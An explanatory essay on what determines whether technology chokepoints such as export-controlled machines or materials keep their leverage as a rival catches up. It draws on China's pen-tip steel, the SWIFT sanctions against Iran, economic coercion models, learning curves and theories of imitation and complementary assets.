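# What predicts whether a technology chokepoint survives a rival's effort to catch up

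## What a technology chokepoint is and what counts as its survival

A technology chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that buyers cannot do without and that one supplier, or a few allied ones, can withhold. It may be a machine, a material, a piece of software or a service. Whoever controls it has supply-side leverage, meaning they can win concessions or impose losses by threatening to stop the supply. Governments often use this leverage through export controls, rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad or require a license for it. In 2018 and 2019 the United States cut the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei off from American technology. According to *Checking China's chokeholds*, an article in the newsletter The Asymmetric, China's main science-funding body responded with an emergency project on chokepoints, and state media published a list of 35 technologies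 for which the country relied too much on foreigners.

A country in that position tries to catch up by making the withheld technology, or an adequate replacement, itself. Some suppliers lose their hold within a few years of using it, while others keep it for decades after the know-how is public. To explain the difference, we first need to define what counts as losing that hold, because people who argue about particular chokepoints often mean different events.

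### Who can use a chokepoint

*Weaponized Interdependence*, an influential 2019 article by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, explains how states gain this kind of power from networks. In many global networks, a few banks, companies or data centres become hubs with far more connections than the rest, because newcomers connect where others already have and large hubs are cheaper to run. Businesses build hubs for efficiency, but states later discover that they can use the ones on their territory to coerce others. A state can watch what passes through a hub, which the article calls the panopticon effect, or it can shut others out or penalise them for using the hub, which is the chokepoint effect.

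To use the chokepoint effect, a state needs physical or legal authority over the hub, and laws and agencies capable of using that authority. Both conditions were met in 2012, when the EU, under American pressure, barred SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, from serving listed Iranian banks. SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, and a bank outside it had no comparable alternative. Getting the ban lifted became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear talks. Farrell and Newman doubt that either the EU or the United States could easily have imposed the ban alone, because the United States had the agencies but SWIFT was based in the EU, where decision-making was fragmented. The United States had the internet's hubs and used them for surveillance, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make its technology companies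 cut other countries off, and several administrations thought an open network served American interests better anyway.

Farrell and Newman distinguish network hubs such as SWIFT, which everybody joins because everybody else has joined, from the older idea of bilateral dependence, in which one country buys a good, such as a special steel, from another and has no substitute supplier. Technology chokepoints come in both forms. The difference affects how long they last because, as Drezner points out in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a buyer has more ways out of a two-sided relationship than out of a system-wide network. But Farrell and Newman's theory is mainly about who can coerce whom. It offers little on duration beyond the reasonable point that states stay locked into a network only until staying is worse for them than leaving.

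### Lead, share and leverage

A technical lead, meaning the best product, gives a supplier no leverage if the second-best product will do. A large market share does not always give leverage either. China makes about 38 billion ballpoint pens a year, more than any other country, but nobody worries about a pen embargo. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people feared that China would exploit its central place in medical supply chains, but Drezner judges that this fear was exaggerated. Oil is vital, but its market has too many sellers to offer a single point of control.

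A supplier's leverage depends on what the buyer would lose if the supply stopped, and for how long, compared with what the supplier would lose by stopping it. A supplier can therefore keep its lead and most of its sales but still lose leverage because the buyer now has an adequate substitute in reserve.

Leverage erodes when the buyer copies the technology, does without it, or buys from someone else. A buyer can do without by redesigning its products or meeting the need in some other way. When Britain held a near monopoly of the communications infrastructure behind international trade before the First World War, for example, Germany tried to get round the British cables by developing wireless. Buying from someone else can be the quickest route, because the other supplier may already have a factory, but it leaves the buyer dependent on a third party's goodwill. This route is also why allies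 matter so much. Farrell and Newman, following an earlier argument of Drezner's, think the most likely way for the United States to lose its financial hubs is for European allies to set up their own, since those allies have the means.

Using a chokepoint as leverage can start to weaken it. China withheld rare-earth exports from Japan in 2010, which seems to have worked at the time, but Drezner judges that it left China with less coercive power in the long run.

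### Four rungs of catch-up

Copying is the route that causes most of the confusion, because it happens in stages and each stage produces an announcement. Four rungs are worth keeping apart:

1. A working prototype. The rival has made the thing at least once, in a laboratory or a pilot plant.
2. A production tool. A factory can run the machine or process day after day with tolerable waste.
3. Commercial scale. Output covers a substantial part of what the rival's own buyers need.
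4. Parity in cost and quality. Buyers who are free to choose the foreign product choose the domestic one about as readily.

Whether a chokepoint has survived depends on which rung is used as the test. A supplier that cares about sales loses little until its rival reaches the fourth rung. A government that wants to be able to threaten a total cut-off may lose most of its power at the third, since a rival state can order its firms to use an expensive and mediocre substitute. Even reaching the first rung can change the bargaining if it persuades the supplier that the rival will reach the rest. Forecasts of when China will make its own lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, disagree partly because they refer to different rungs.

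### China's ballpoint-pen tips

The tip of a ballpoint pen, a ball held in a socket, is a small case that shows all four. China made the tungsten-carbide balls and exported them, as Yang and Sun explain in *The write stuff* (2017), although popular retellings, including The Asymmetric's, say it could not make them. The difficulty was the free-cutting stainless steel for the socket, which must be soft enough to machine very finely but hard enough to wear well. The socket has five ink grooves cut to within thousandths of a millimetre. Caixin Global's *China Steelmaker Finally Puts the Ball in Ballpoint Pen* (2017) reported that China bought more than 1,000 tonnes of this steel a year, largely from Japan and Switzerland. At 120,000 yuan a tonne, it cost about 120 million yuan ($17.3 million) a year.

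In 2011 the Chinese government launched a research project on pen-making materials and equipment. According to The Asymmetric, the steelmaker TISCO (Taiyuan Iron and Steel) received 60 million yuan of state money. But a senior figure in the Chinese pen-makers' association told the news site Huanqiu that nearly 60 million covered ink, steel wire and machinery together, and was spread over several institutes and firms. The second account seems better informed. TISCO had no recipe to work from, because foreign mills kept their proportions of trace elements secret. Its engineers ran thousands of experiments. The lead engineer credits watching someone knead dough for the breakthrough, which was that additives blended evenly into the liquid steel when they went in as fine particles instead of lumps.

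Xinhuanet's *圆珠笔的第一个“中国笔尖”竟是这样诞生的* (2019), a report on how the first Chinese pen tip came about, describes steel trials that began in a furnace holding a few hundred kilograms, moved to one or two tonnes, and then to furnaces of 45 and 90 tonnes. The state project passed its final review in 2015. TISCO announced a marketable steel in September 2016, and a second announcement in January 2017 made news worldwide. The State Council of China (2017) said the steel's quality matched that of imports. Company officials expected to replace imports within two years, according to China Daily's *China set to make own ballpoint pen tips* (2017).

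Pen makers ordered a few tens of kilograms to try, ran them through a three-month production cycle, and slowly ordered more. In September 2019 TISCO's lead engineer hoped for about 5% of the home market that year and 20% the next. So the rival had reached the second rung by 2016, and official sources were claiming by early 2017 that it had reached the fourth, though it had barely begun on the third.

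The pen makers went on importing steel mostly because it had to match their machines and ink. To satisfy export customers, Chinese firms had bought integrated tip-making machines from the Swiss company Mikron, at more than 4 million yuan apiece as early as the 1990s. Those machines needed better wire than Chinese mills then made, so the firms bought Japanese wire, along with German and Japanese ink to match. The Asymmetric article reports that TISCO's new steel did not fit well with this setup. Switching would also have saved very little. By Xinhuanet's figures, an ingot of a little over a tonne yields some three million tips, so the steel in each costs roughly 0.04 yuan, and saving a fraction of that did not justify risking a batch of leaking pens. The steelmakers had little reason to push for the switch either, because one day's output from a mill might last the whole pen industry a year,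 as the association's spokesman told Huanqiu.

Even so, Xinhuanet and Huanqiu both report that the foreign suppliers' price fell to about 90,000 yuan a tonne almost as soon as a Chinese version of the steel existed. Both accounts rely on people with a stake in the project, so the figure is uncertain. If it is right, saving 30,000 yuan a tonne on 1,000 tonnes a year would have repaid the state's money in about two years, even if the pen makers had never bought any Chinese steel.

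The later evidence is patchy. The Asymmetric, writing about five years after the ZTE and Huawei sanctions, says that China still "reportedly" imports 80% of its ballpoints. It gives no source for the figure, which seems to have been derived by subtracting TISCO's 20% target from 100%. According to People's Daily Online's *Four in every 10 ballpoint pens in China come from one town* (2026), a single firm in Hangzhou was making 2 billion tips a month by May 2026 and exporting to India and Italy. The article doesn't state where the steel or the cutting machines came from. Mikron still sells a complete line for making tips, from wire cutter to writing test. Some of China's dependence may have shifted from the tips to the steel and machines used to make them.

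This hardly counts as a chokepoint. None of these accounts mentions a threat to withhold the steel, and $17 million a year would give a seller little leverage. If Japan and Switzerland had stopped selling it in 2019, when they and other foreign mills still had perhaps 95% of the market, pen makers would have had some months of trouble with their machines and ink, but probably nothing much worse. China already had a proven recipe for the steel and a 90-tonne furnace to make it in.

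### What might predict survival

Six factors recur in explanations of why some chokepoints last. Capital intensity is how much a newcomer must invest before it can sell its first competitive unit, and high capital intensity should protect the incumbent. Learning-curve depth is how far cost and quality still depend on accumulated production experience. It should also protect the incumbent, because a rival can get that experience only by producing, at first badly. Independent suppliers, which can sell to the rival without the consent of the government holding the chokepoint, weaken a chokepoint, and even one good supplier may be enough to end that government's leverage.

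System integration means making many demanding parts work together, so that one weak part spoils the whole. It should slow a rival that masters the parts one at a time. Ecosystem complements are the other products, software, skills and customers that make a technology useful. They should keep buyers with the incumbent even after a rival has a good product, as the pen makers' machines and ink did. The last of the six is the rival's resources: money, engineers, a home market and political patience. More of them should shorten a chokepoint's life, but the pen case shows that a country can have plenty of all four when hardly anyone there wants to switch.

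Two other possible predictors are less settled. The first is how easily know-how spreads. Know-how that spreads through documents or through people who change jobs should help the rival, while tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot write down, should slow it. The second is a moving frontier, meaning the leader's own continued progress, which should protect the leader because the rival has more to catch up on. But fast change can also weaken the leader's control. Drezner argues that control is fragile in sectors open to disruptive innovation and sturdier where the technology demands massive fixed investment, so it matters whether the innovation comes from the leader or from somebody else.

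Testing these claims against history runs into selection bias, because people remember the chokepoints that lasted for decades or collapsed in public and forget the dependencies that a buyer quietly designed away. Drezner describes a version of this bias that is harder to correct for. Many attempts at coercion fail because the targets saw them coming and took precautions, and suppliers who suspect that their hold is weak hesitate to use it. Both effects remove easily broken chokepoints from the sample before anyone tests them, so the ones that remain will look sturdier than chokepoints in general. Publicity can also bring a case into the sample. Hardly anyone abroad would have heard about China's pen tips if Premier Li Keqiang had not asked, in early 2016, why the country could not make them. By TISCO's own account, it had largely worked out the steel's properties before he asked.

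One partial remedy is to start from a list drawn up before the results were known. Made in China 2025, the industrial plan Beijing published in 2015, is such a list, although Beijing chose the sectors for their importance to China, not at random. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* found that Chinese firms gained market share from established foreign companies in every sector the plan targeted, but that China still depended heavily on foreign suppliers for high-end machine tools, commercial aircraft, some medicines and the most advanced chips.

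## Economic models of leverage: suppliers, substitutes and the cost of using it

Economists have recently built models that quantify what a buyer would lose if a supply stopped. The most developed is in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026). In this model, one powerful country, the hegemon, sells something that other countries use. The main example is the American-led system of financial services, but the argument applies to any sector where products become cheaper or more useful as more people use them.

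### What a buyer will give up to keep the supply

In the model, every government first sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms, and cannot change them later. Next, the hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer: meet certain demands or lose access to the hegemon's products. It may demand a payment, a change in what the firm buys, or a political concession. Finally, the firms accept or refuse, and produce with whatever inputs they still have.

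A firm complies with the hegemon's demands if doing so leaves it at least as well off as refusing. If it earns 100 a year with the hegemon's input and would earn 60 with the best substitute, it will accept only demands that cost it 40 a year or less. If V is the firm's profit with the input, V° its profit without it, and T the cost of the demands, the firm complies as long as V − T ≥ V°. The hegemon's power over the firm is the gap V − V°.

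The hegemon can widen this gap by making its own product more attractive or the substitute worse, and cheap exports can do both. Clayton and colleagues suggest that China may gain power by subsidising its manufactured exports, because low prices discourage other countries from building factories large enough to replace those imports. Under textbook trade theory, a country with market power should instead raise its export prices.

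A buyer's government wants to raise the 60. A domestic substitute does this even if hardly anyone buys it, which may be why foreign mills reportedly cut the price of pen-tip steel by a quarter once a Chinese version existed. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, apply the same reasoning to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Threatening to withhold those machines from China is powerful only to the extent that China can't buy or make close substitutes.

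### Why the last few percent of supply matter most

Two numbers determine how much a cut-off raises the cost of foreign supplies. The first, ω (omega), is the share of a country's spending on a given kind of import that goes to the hegemon, and which the hegemon could therefore withhold. The second, σ (sigma), is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between different countries' versions when relative prices change. A high σ means that the versions are nearly interchangeable. If the hegemon withholds its share, the price of the whole basket of foreign supplies rises by this factor:

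(1/(1−ω))^(1/(σ−1))

This is an effective price: the buyer must spend more to get the same use out of the remaining suppliers, even if none of them raises its prices. If the hegemon withholds 95%, the first part of the expression is 1/0.05, or 20. With a σ of 6, the exponent is 1/5, so the basket becomes about 1.8 times as expensive.

| Share withheld (ω) | Price multiple, σ = 6 | Price multiple, σ = 1.78 |
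|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.5 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 366 |

Clayton and his co-authors use 6 for goods and non-financial services, in line with common estimates from trade research. For finance they use 1.78, a blend of estimates for financial services (1.6) and insurance (2.2). The table shows that a 99% share of something easy to replace gives less leverage than an 85% share of something hard to replace. Where replacement is hard, a small second source greatly reduces leverage. If the other suppliers' share grows from 1% to 15%, the multiple falls from 366 to 11.

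Clayton and colleagues conclude that the United States and its allies would suffer an "enormous loss of power" if their share of the world's financial services fell from 90% to 80%. A small or medium-sized country could withstand much of their pressure by using a new provider that supplied the lost 10%. It would not become equally dependent on that provider, because a 10% share gives its holder little power.

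The price multiples exaggerate the effect, though, because buyers can also turn to domestic suppliers and most sectors are only a small part of an economy. The full measure of power allows for both. In its simplest version, the buyer's loss grows with the logarithm of the price multiple, so a fall in share from 90% to 80% reduces the loss by about 30%. That is a large reduction for a modest change in suppliers, but I would not call it enormous.

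A usable home product also limits the damage a cut-off can do. Under the paper's settings for goods, domestic and foreign versions are close enough substitutes that even a complete cut-off causes only a limited loss. Under its settings for finance, the loss grows without limit as the hegemon's share approaches 100%.

A more serious problem for technology is that the formula treats the buyer as small enough for the remaining suppliers to serve at unchanged prices. That is reasonable for a mid-sized country looking for another bank, but much less so for China looking for advanced chips or the machines that make them. New factories take years to build, so a supplier with 5% of the market can't quickly multiply its output by twenty. In a capital-intensive industry, a second source removes much of the leverage only if it can expand production.

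### Coalitions that have to hold together

Several suppliers can have as much leverage as a single supplier if they withhold together. Clayton and colleagues measure the power of the United States alone and of an American coalition that includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In many countries this coalition provides more than 80 or 90% of imported financial services. Its power would rise considerably if Singapore joined, because Singapore is one of the few large alternative suppliers left.

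The same arithmetic makes a coalition fragile. Suppose its members supply 95% of a product with a σ of 1.78, and a member with 10% leaves. A cut-off would then multiply the price by 11 instead of 47, although the coalition still has 85% of the market. The member that leaves can also expect to do very well, since buyers will pay a high price for the only supply they can get. The temptation to defect is therefore strongest where the coalition's joint leverage is greatest. The model omits this temptation because it takes the coalition's membership as given.

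*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines how a hegemon might coerce others by pressing firms or governments. To stop sales of lithography machines to China, for instance, the United States could press either ASML or the Dutch government. Firms are easier to push in one respect, because each considers only its own costs. If the hegemon wants them to drop a rival's technology, such as Huawei's network equipment, each firm that gives in makes the technology less useful to the rest, who then give in more easily. A government takes these effects into account and resists more. But pressing a government lets the hegemon use its hold over one industry to change what another industry does. This could matter a great deal in a coalition, since an ally's government may need much more from the United States than its toolmaker does.

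The leader can push its allies only so hard. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, a 2024 article on American chip controls, argues that the United States needs enough of an advantage over its allies to reward and punish them, but that allies who depend on it too much could be trapped in policies against their own interests. Allies who feel trapped have a reason to build alternatives, as Farrell and Newman warn.

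### How expected coercion produces substitutes

In the basic version of the model, a buyer's government knows that the hegemon will take the whole gap between 100 and 60. Domestic firms will end up with 60 however good the foreign input is, so the government can help them only by raising the 60. It can do this because the home alternative improves with use, as a payment system does when more banks join it. Every purchase from the hegemon holds the home alternative back, so the government's best policy is to subsidise it and ban the foreign input.

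Suppose using only the home product raises the 60 to 70. The country is better off than under coercion, but it has given up the 100 available in a world without threats, and the hegemon now gets nothing. Each country that leaves also makes the hegemon's system less useful to those that stay, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

The paper presents complete separation as an extreme result, and two details of the mathematics narrow the general lesson. In the basic model, the government would pay the same rate of subsidy even without a threat, because home firms ignore the benefits that their own use brings to other users. The threat adds the restriction on the foreign product. In the general version, a government's best response to expected coercion is to do nothing if its policies cannot improve its firms' fallback through either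 economies of scale or prices.

A rival that expects coercion should therefore try hardest to catch up where extra production would improve its substitute most. Economies of scale, and probably learning from experience too, increase the supplier's leverage today by making the rival's product a poor substitute, but they also increase the rival's reward for producing at a loss until the product improves.

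Governments do seem to anticipate coercion in roughly this way. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) measures power between two countries by comparing how much each depends on imports from the other, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. It follows pairs of countries over 20 years and finds that worsening relations led countries to adjust their trade to build power. One response, in cases where political turnover had soured relations, was to limit imports, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Liu and Yang also found, using a database of millions of events between governments, that greater imbalances of power led to more negotiation. These patterns in overall trade are evidence that governments try to reduce their dependence, but a country can do that by buying elsewhere without learning to make anything new.

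### When a supplier gains by limiting itself

If the prospect of coercion drives buyers away, the hegemon may do better by limiting its power in advance. Suppose it can promise to take no more than 10 of the firm's 100. The firm keeps 90, more than the 70 it would earn with the home product, so its government lets it keep buying. The hegemon collects 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, a promise to take a small enough share always leaves the hegemon better off than no promise. Other countries gain too. On this view, powerful states support bodies such as the World Trade Organization partly because rules that restrain them keep other countries in their networks.

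The promise works only if buyers believe it, and a rival has to worry that it could be broken by the next government or in the next crisis. Clayton and his co-authors think that weaker commitment to the old rules by both the United States and China may help explain the recent surge in economic threats.

This advice is also hard to apply to controls meant to deny supply. In the model, the hegemon wants concessions, it never demands more than the target will accept, and no one loses the supply. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* describes American chip controls as meant to keep advanced technology from China, so a promise to go on selling would defeat their purpose. A government with this aim has to decide how strict its controls should be.

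### Strict and lenient export controls

*Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (Yoon, Oh, Bae, Cheng and Jung, 2026) analyses that choice with a game-theoretic model. According to the summary in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones let the rival keep evading them. In the model, the most effective controls combine calibrated enforcement with compliance costs that exporting firms can manage.

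Strictness might backfire partly because it changes who wants the substitute. If foreign mills had stopped selling pen-tip steel, for example, China's reluctant pen makers would have had to buy from the Chinese mill and would have helped it fix its faults. A complete ban can give a rival's producers the home market that subsidies alone did not. By the same reasoning, a ban that is strict on paper but easy to evade looks like a poor choice, since the rival knows to prepare and can still get the technology.

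*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, by contrast, uses a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds, to argue that the United States can use its present lead in semiconductors to force difficult trade-offs on China. The two conclusions are compatible, because a control can impose heavy costs now and cause more innovation later. Which effect matters more depends on whether the rival's extra effort succeeds. Game theory can explain why a rival would try harder, but it can't predict how far the rival will get, because that depends on how hard the technology is to copy.

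### What the supplier loses by stopping sales

Lost sales are another cost of using leverage. They play almost no part in Clayton and his co-authors' model, where the hegemon threatens one tiny firm at a time and loses nothing by cutting it off. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) count the losses on both sides. They simulated a break in trade between each pair of 80 economies, 3,160 breaks in all, over a period too short for prices to adjust. Buyers and sellers could replace only part of the trade they lost.

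In the median pair, one country would lose more than four times as much from a break as the other, relative to the size of its economy. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less. The United States would lose a smaller share than its partner in all 79 of its relationships, and China would in all but one. Most of this difference comes from size, because the same dollar loss is a smaller fraction of a larger economy.

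This measure helps judge who could better endure a complete break, but it can miss a chokepoint. It ranks the Netherlands as weaker than China, even though a Dutch company makes machines that China badly wants and cannot yet replace.

### Why the models measure size better than lifespan

Clayton and colleagues model the medium run, in which firms have time to rearrange their purchases after a cut-off but nobody has time to build a new industry. They leave the time it takes to build one to future research. Two products with the same values of ω and σ therefore give their suppliers the same leverage today, even if a rival could copy one in two years and the other only in twenty. Applied to pen-tip steel in 2015, the formula would have captured the foreign mills' high share, but not the fact that a Chinese mill was a year away from announcing its own steel.

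The available data are also coarse. The paper's main estimates divide each economy into finance and everything else, which is too broad a split to show the importance of a single vital machine. Clayton and his co-authors acknowledge that this may hide China's hold on rare earths. Their more detailed version still relies on elasticities for whole industries.

One factor that might explain why chokepoints last, the number of independent suppliers, enters the formula directly through the share that the hegemon does not control. Another, ecosystem complements, enters the wider model through the benefits of using what everyone else uses. Capital intensity, learning and system integration have no terms of their own and affect the result only by making substitutes scarcer or worse. The formula treats a substitute that is bad because it is new the same as one that will stay bad.

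In the simplest version of the power measure, a supplier whose share falls from 99% to 90% can threaten only half as much damage but loses less than a tenth of its sales. The models therefore imply that a supplier can lose much of its leverage well before its revenue falls noticeably.

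## Models of why copying is hard: learning, complexity, capital and complements

Whether a poor substitute will improve, and how soon, depends on why the technology is hard to copy. Economists and management researchers have several models of what makes copying hard, mostly about companies competing for profit. These models differ on how long a lead should last.

### Learning by producing

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubled. Under Wright's law, if the first unit costs c, the nth unit costs c × n^(−b), where b is larger for products whose cost falls faster with experience. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, b is about 0.32.

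Suppose a leader has made 100 times as many units as its rival. The rival's unit cost is then 100^0.32, or about 4.4, times the leader's. This assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, but in practice engineers change jobs, toolmakers serve both firms, and anyone who buys the product can take it apart. If the rival learns a third as much from each unit the leader makes as from each of its own, it has the equivalent of about 34 units of experience to the leader's 100, and its unit cost is only about 1.4 times the leader's. The ratio would stay at about 1.4 even if the leader had made a million times as many units as the rival, because a third of that experience would reach the rival.

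A steep learning curve protects a leader for long only if what it learns stays inside its factories. Whether it does depends largely on how tacit the know-how is. Spies can steal written knowledge, but tacit knowledge is hard to transfer unless the people who have it can demonstrate it, as the economist David Teece points out in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of an influential 1986 paper.

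Teece's example of petrochemical catalysts is close to a chokepoint. A catalyst's most important properties come from its physical structure, but a chemist can't work out how to make the catalyst by analysing that structure. A company that licenses a process using the catalyst has to keep buying it from the inventor. If the licensee breaks the contract, the inventor can cut off the supply and perhaps shut the licensee's plant.

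The rival can also learn by making more. Suppose the leader has made 100 units and the rival has made one, and each now makes ten a year. The rival's costs fall from 4.4 times the leader's to 2.1 times after one year and about 1.25 times after ten. If the rival can sell only one unit a year, its costs are still 2.5 times the leader's after ten years. A big home market therefore helps the rival a great deal, but a leader that keeps selling there takes orders the rival could have learned from.

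A government can also pay for the learning. If the leader's costs stayed constant, a rival would spend about 40% more per unit than the leader, on average, over its first 100 units. Few companies could bear such a loss for long, but a large state with a strategic reason to pay might manage it without much difficulty. Measured learning rates vary widely between industries, though, and Wright's law applies only once the rival can make something usable.

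### When every step has to work

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled products that lose much of their value if a single task goes wrong. The name comes from the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In the model,

expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

In this equation, n is the number of tasks, and each q is the average share of the product's full value that survives that task. The amount of capital is k, α measures how strongly output depends on capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task is done perfectly. Because the model multiplies the q's together, extra workers can't make up for bad work in the same chain of tasks, just as, in Kremer's example, two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

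In a long process, even a small error rate at each step can make most attempts fail. Suppose a process has 500 steps and any single mistake ruins the product. A rival that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all 500 right only 0.7% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 61% of the time.

At 99% success per step, the rival gets a working product about once in 150 attempts. That is enough to build and announce a prototype, but not to run a factory. Halving the error rate to 0.5% per step raises the overall success rate only to 8%. A second halving raises it to 29%, and a third to 54%. An observer extrapolating from the early results would think the rival was making no progress, even though it had been cutting its errors at a steady pace.

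Mistakes do less damage in real factories than this model implies, because factories inspect work along the way and repair some of it. Fixing half of all mistakes has the same effect as halving the error rate.

Weak steps also reduce the reward for improving the others. In Kremer's model, halving skill in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, would cut output by 75%. It would also cut the gain from being better at any other task by 75%, so people would have less reason to train for it. Because these effects multiply, a rival gains a great deal from fixing its last weak step once all the others are good.

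Firms usually escape this trap by importing what they make badly. Kremer argues that trade restrictions, especially limits on quantity, can paralyse production by stopping firms from getting round a bottleneck. McDonald's in Russia could neither buy good enough beef locally nor import it, so the company arranged its own beef production. But a firm that makes more of its own inputs has more steps that can go wrong.

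*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on economic development, applies similar reasoning to whole economies. A problem at one point in a production chain can greatly reduce output further along if the inputs are hard to substitute for one another. An export control on one such input should do the most harm to buyers whose other industries work well, but those buyers also have the most to gain from replacing it.

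### When the parts depend on one another

In Kremer's model, improving any step improves the product. Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, studied a harder problem, in which an apparent improvement to one part can make the whole worse. Rivkin wrote about business strategies, but the argument also applies to machines and factories.

Researchers picture the problem as a landscape in which each point is a combination of choices and its height is how well that combination performs. If the choices don't affect one another, the landscape is a single hill, and a firm that keeps making small improvements will reach the top. If they affect one another a lot, there are many peaks, most of them low. A firm that changes one thing at a time soon gets stuck on a low peak, where any single change lowers performance even though a much better combination exists.

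Rivkin showed that finding the best combination of choices is mathematically intractable, meaning that as the choices multiply, no known method reliably finds the answer in a reasonable time. Copying the leader's whole design is also risky, because small errors cause large losses. The model leaves out the usual barriers, such as scarce resources and retaliation by the leader, so these results come from complexity alone. They may explain why competitors sometimes fail to match a public design even after adopting many of its most important elements.

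The pattern of connections matters as well as their number. Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy (2008), in *The Dual Role of Modularity*, simulated 100 firms, each with 24 yes-or-no decisions, which allow almost 17 million combinations. The value of each decision depended on five others on average. The firms first improved their designs by trial and error, and then the weakest tenth copied from the strongest.

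When the researchers grouped the decisions into four self-contained modules, imitation eroded the leaders' advantage. When they moved 3 of the 120 connections from inside modules to between them, the leaders stayed ahead. Copying single decisions did not benefit the imitators.

IBM may have experienced something similar with its System/360 computers. Their modular architecture sped up design improvements but also helped other companies sell devices that plugged into IBM's machines. Ethiraj and colleagues cite Baldwin and Clark's observation that IBM's dominance in hardware began to decline at about the time modular architectures emerged. A technology with standard connections between its parts should therefore be a weaker chokepoint than an equally advanced one whose makers have to adjust every part to the others.

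Complexity can also hinder the leader. In a follow-up paper, *Reproducing Knowledge*, Rivkin found that very intricate strategies are as hard for their owner to repeat in a new setting as for outsiders to imitate. The leader's advantage is greatest at moderate complexity, where its better information lets it reproduce what others can't. Engineers who move to the rival should narrow that advantage, since they take some of the information with them.

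These simulated imitators have very little information, though. Real engineers have physics and test equipment, and they know that a solution exists because somebody is selling it. They also may not need to reach the leader's peak if a lower one gives them an adequate product. Even a poor copy can help. *How Much to Copy?*, a 2010 simulation study, found that imitation can benefit a firm by dislodging it from its current practices, after which trial and error may lead to better ones.

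### Capital and the threat of a price war

Some technologies are easier to understand, but their markets are extremely expensive to enter. Two ideas from economics explain why the expense deters newcomers. Minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which unit costs are about as low as they can go. A sunk cost is money a firm can't recover by selling its assets if the venture fails.

Ignoring interest, a factory that costs $10 billion and can make a million units a year for ten years adds $1,000 to the cost of each unit at full capacity and $4,000 at a quarter of capacity. If nobody else has a use for the building and its machines, most of the $10 billion is sunk.

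Now suppose each unit also needs $500 of materials and labour. An incumbent that has already paid for its factory will keep producing at any price above $500, because stopping would not bring the $10 billion back. A newcomer will build a factory only if it expects a price of at least $1,500. It may stay away even when the market price is $2,000, because the incumbents could cut their prices as soon as it arrived.

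A state that accepts losses can remove this deterrent by paying for the factory, because its firm can then survive at $500 too. Export controls weaken the deterrent further, because a leader barred from selling in the rival's market can't start a price war there.

Capital intensity should therefore protect a chokepoint well against private companies and against small countries whose entire demand would use only part of one factory's output, but much less well against a large, rich state. That state still needs machines for the factory, however, and money alone won't get them if the leader is withholding them.

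Capital barriers also tend to rise as an industry settles down. In Teece's account, firms first try out competing designs with general-purpose equipment. Once one design wins, they compete on price and depend much more on scale, learning and specialised machinery. A latecomer then has to spend more to enter, but it knows which design to build. Committing to a design too early can be ruinous. The British company de Havilland put its Comet jet airliner into production before Boeing's 707, but the Comet had technical and commercial flaws, and de Havilland's sunk costs and damaged reputation left it unable to switch to the winning design.

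### Good products that nobody uses

Teece's main example is the CT scanner, which takes cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI invented it and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals weren't used to such sophisticated equipment, so they needed a lot of training and servicing, which EMI couldn't provide. Competitors could also take the scanner apart and copy its essential features.

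General Electric and another American supplier, Technicare, already had experience selling and servicing medical equipment. GE began taking orders in 1976. EMI had lost the lead by 1978 and was out of the business by the eighth year. American rules introduced in 1977 to restrain hospital spending also shrank the market, but Teece mainly blames EMI's lack of complementary assets, the other things a product needs to succeed.

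Some of these assets are generic. Most of the equipment for making running shoes, for example, will make any brand of shoe, so a newcomer can easily get hold of it. Cospecialised assets are harder to get, because the product and the asset depend on each other. Mazda's rotary engine needed specialised repair shops, and those shops needed customers with rotary engines. A rival with a new product has to persuade other firms to make investments that will be worthless if the product fails. Those firms would rather wait until the product succeeds, but it can't succeed without their investments.

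Teece originally asked who profits from an invention that works commercially. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) acknowledges that this left aside why inventions so often fail to reach the market. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) offer an explanation for why some technologies reach the market but spread slowly. They distinguish how well a technology performs as developed from how well it performs in use. For example, an excellent electric car is not much use without places to charge it. How fast a new technology replaces an old one depends on how soon its complements arrive and how much the old one can still improve in the meantime.

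They tested this idea on ten new generations of lithography equipment introduced between 1972 and 2009. Each performed better than the market leader of its day, and chipmakers knew about it and wanted better performance. Even so, some generations took over quickly, others slowly, and some never did. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that one technology performed three or four times better than the existing one but lacked a critical complement, like a superb camera with only poor film available. Generations that reached mainstream use usually took about twice as long as the three to five years predicted in industry roadmaps.

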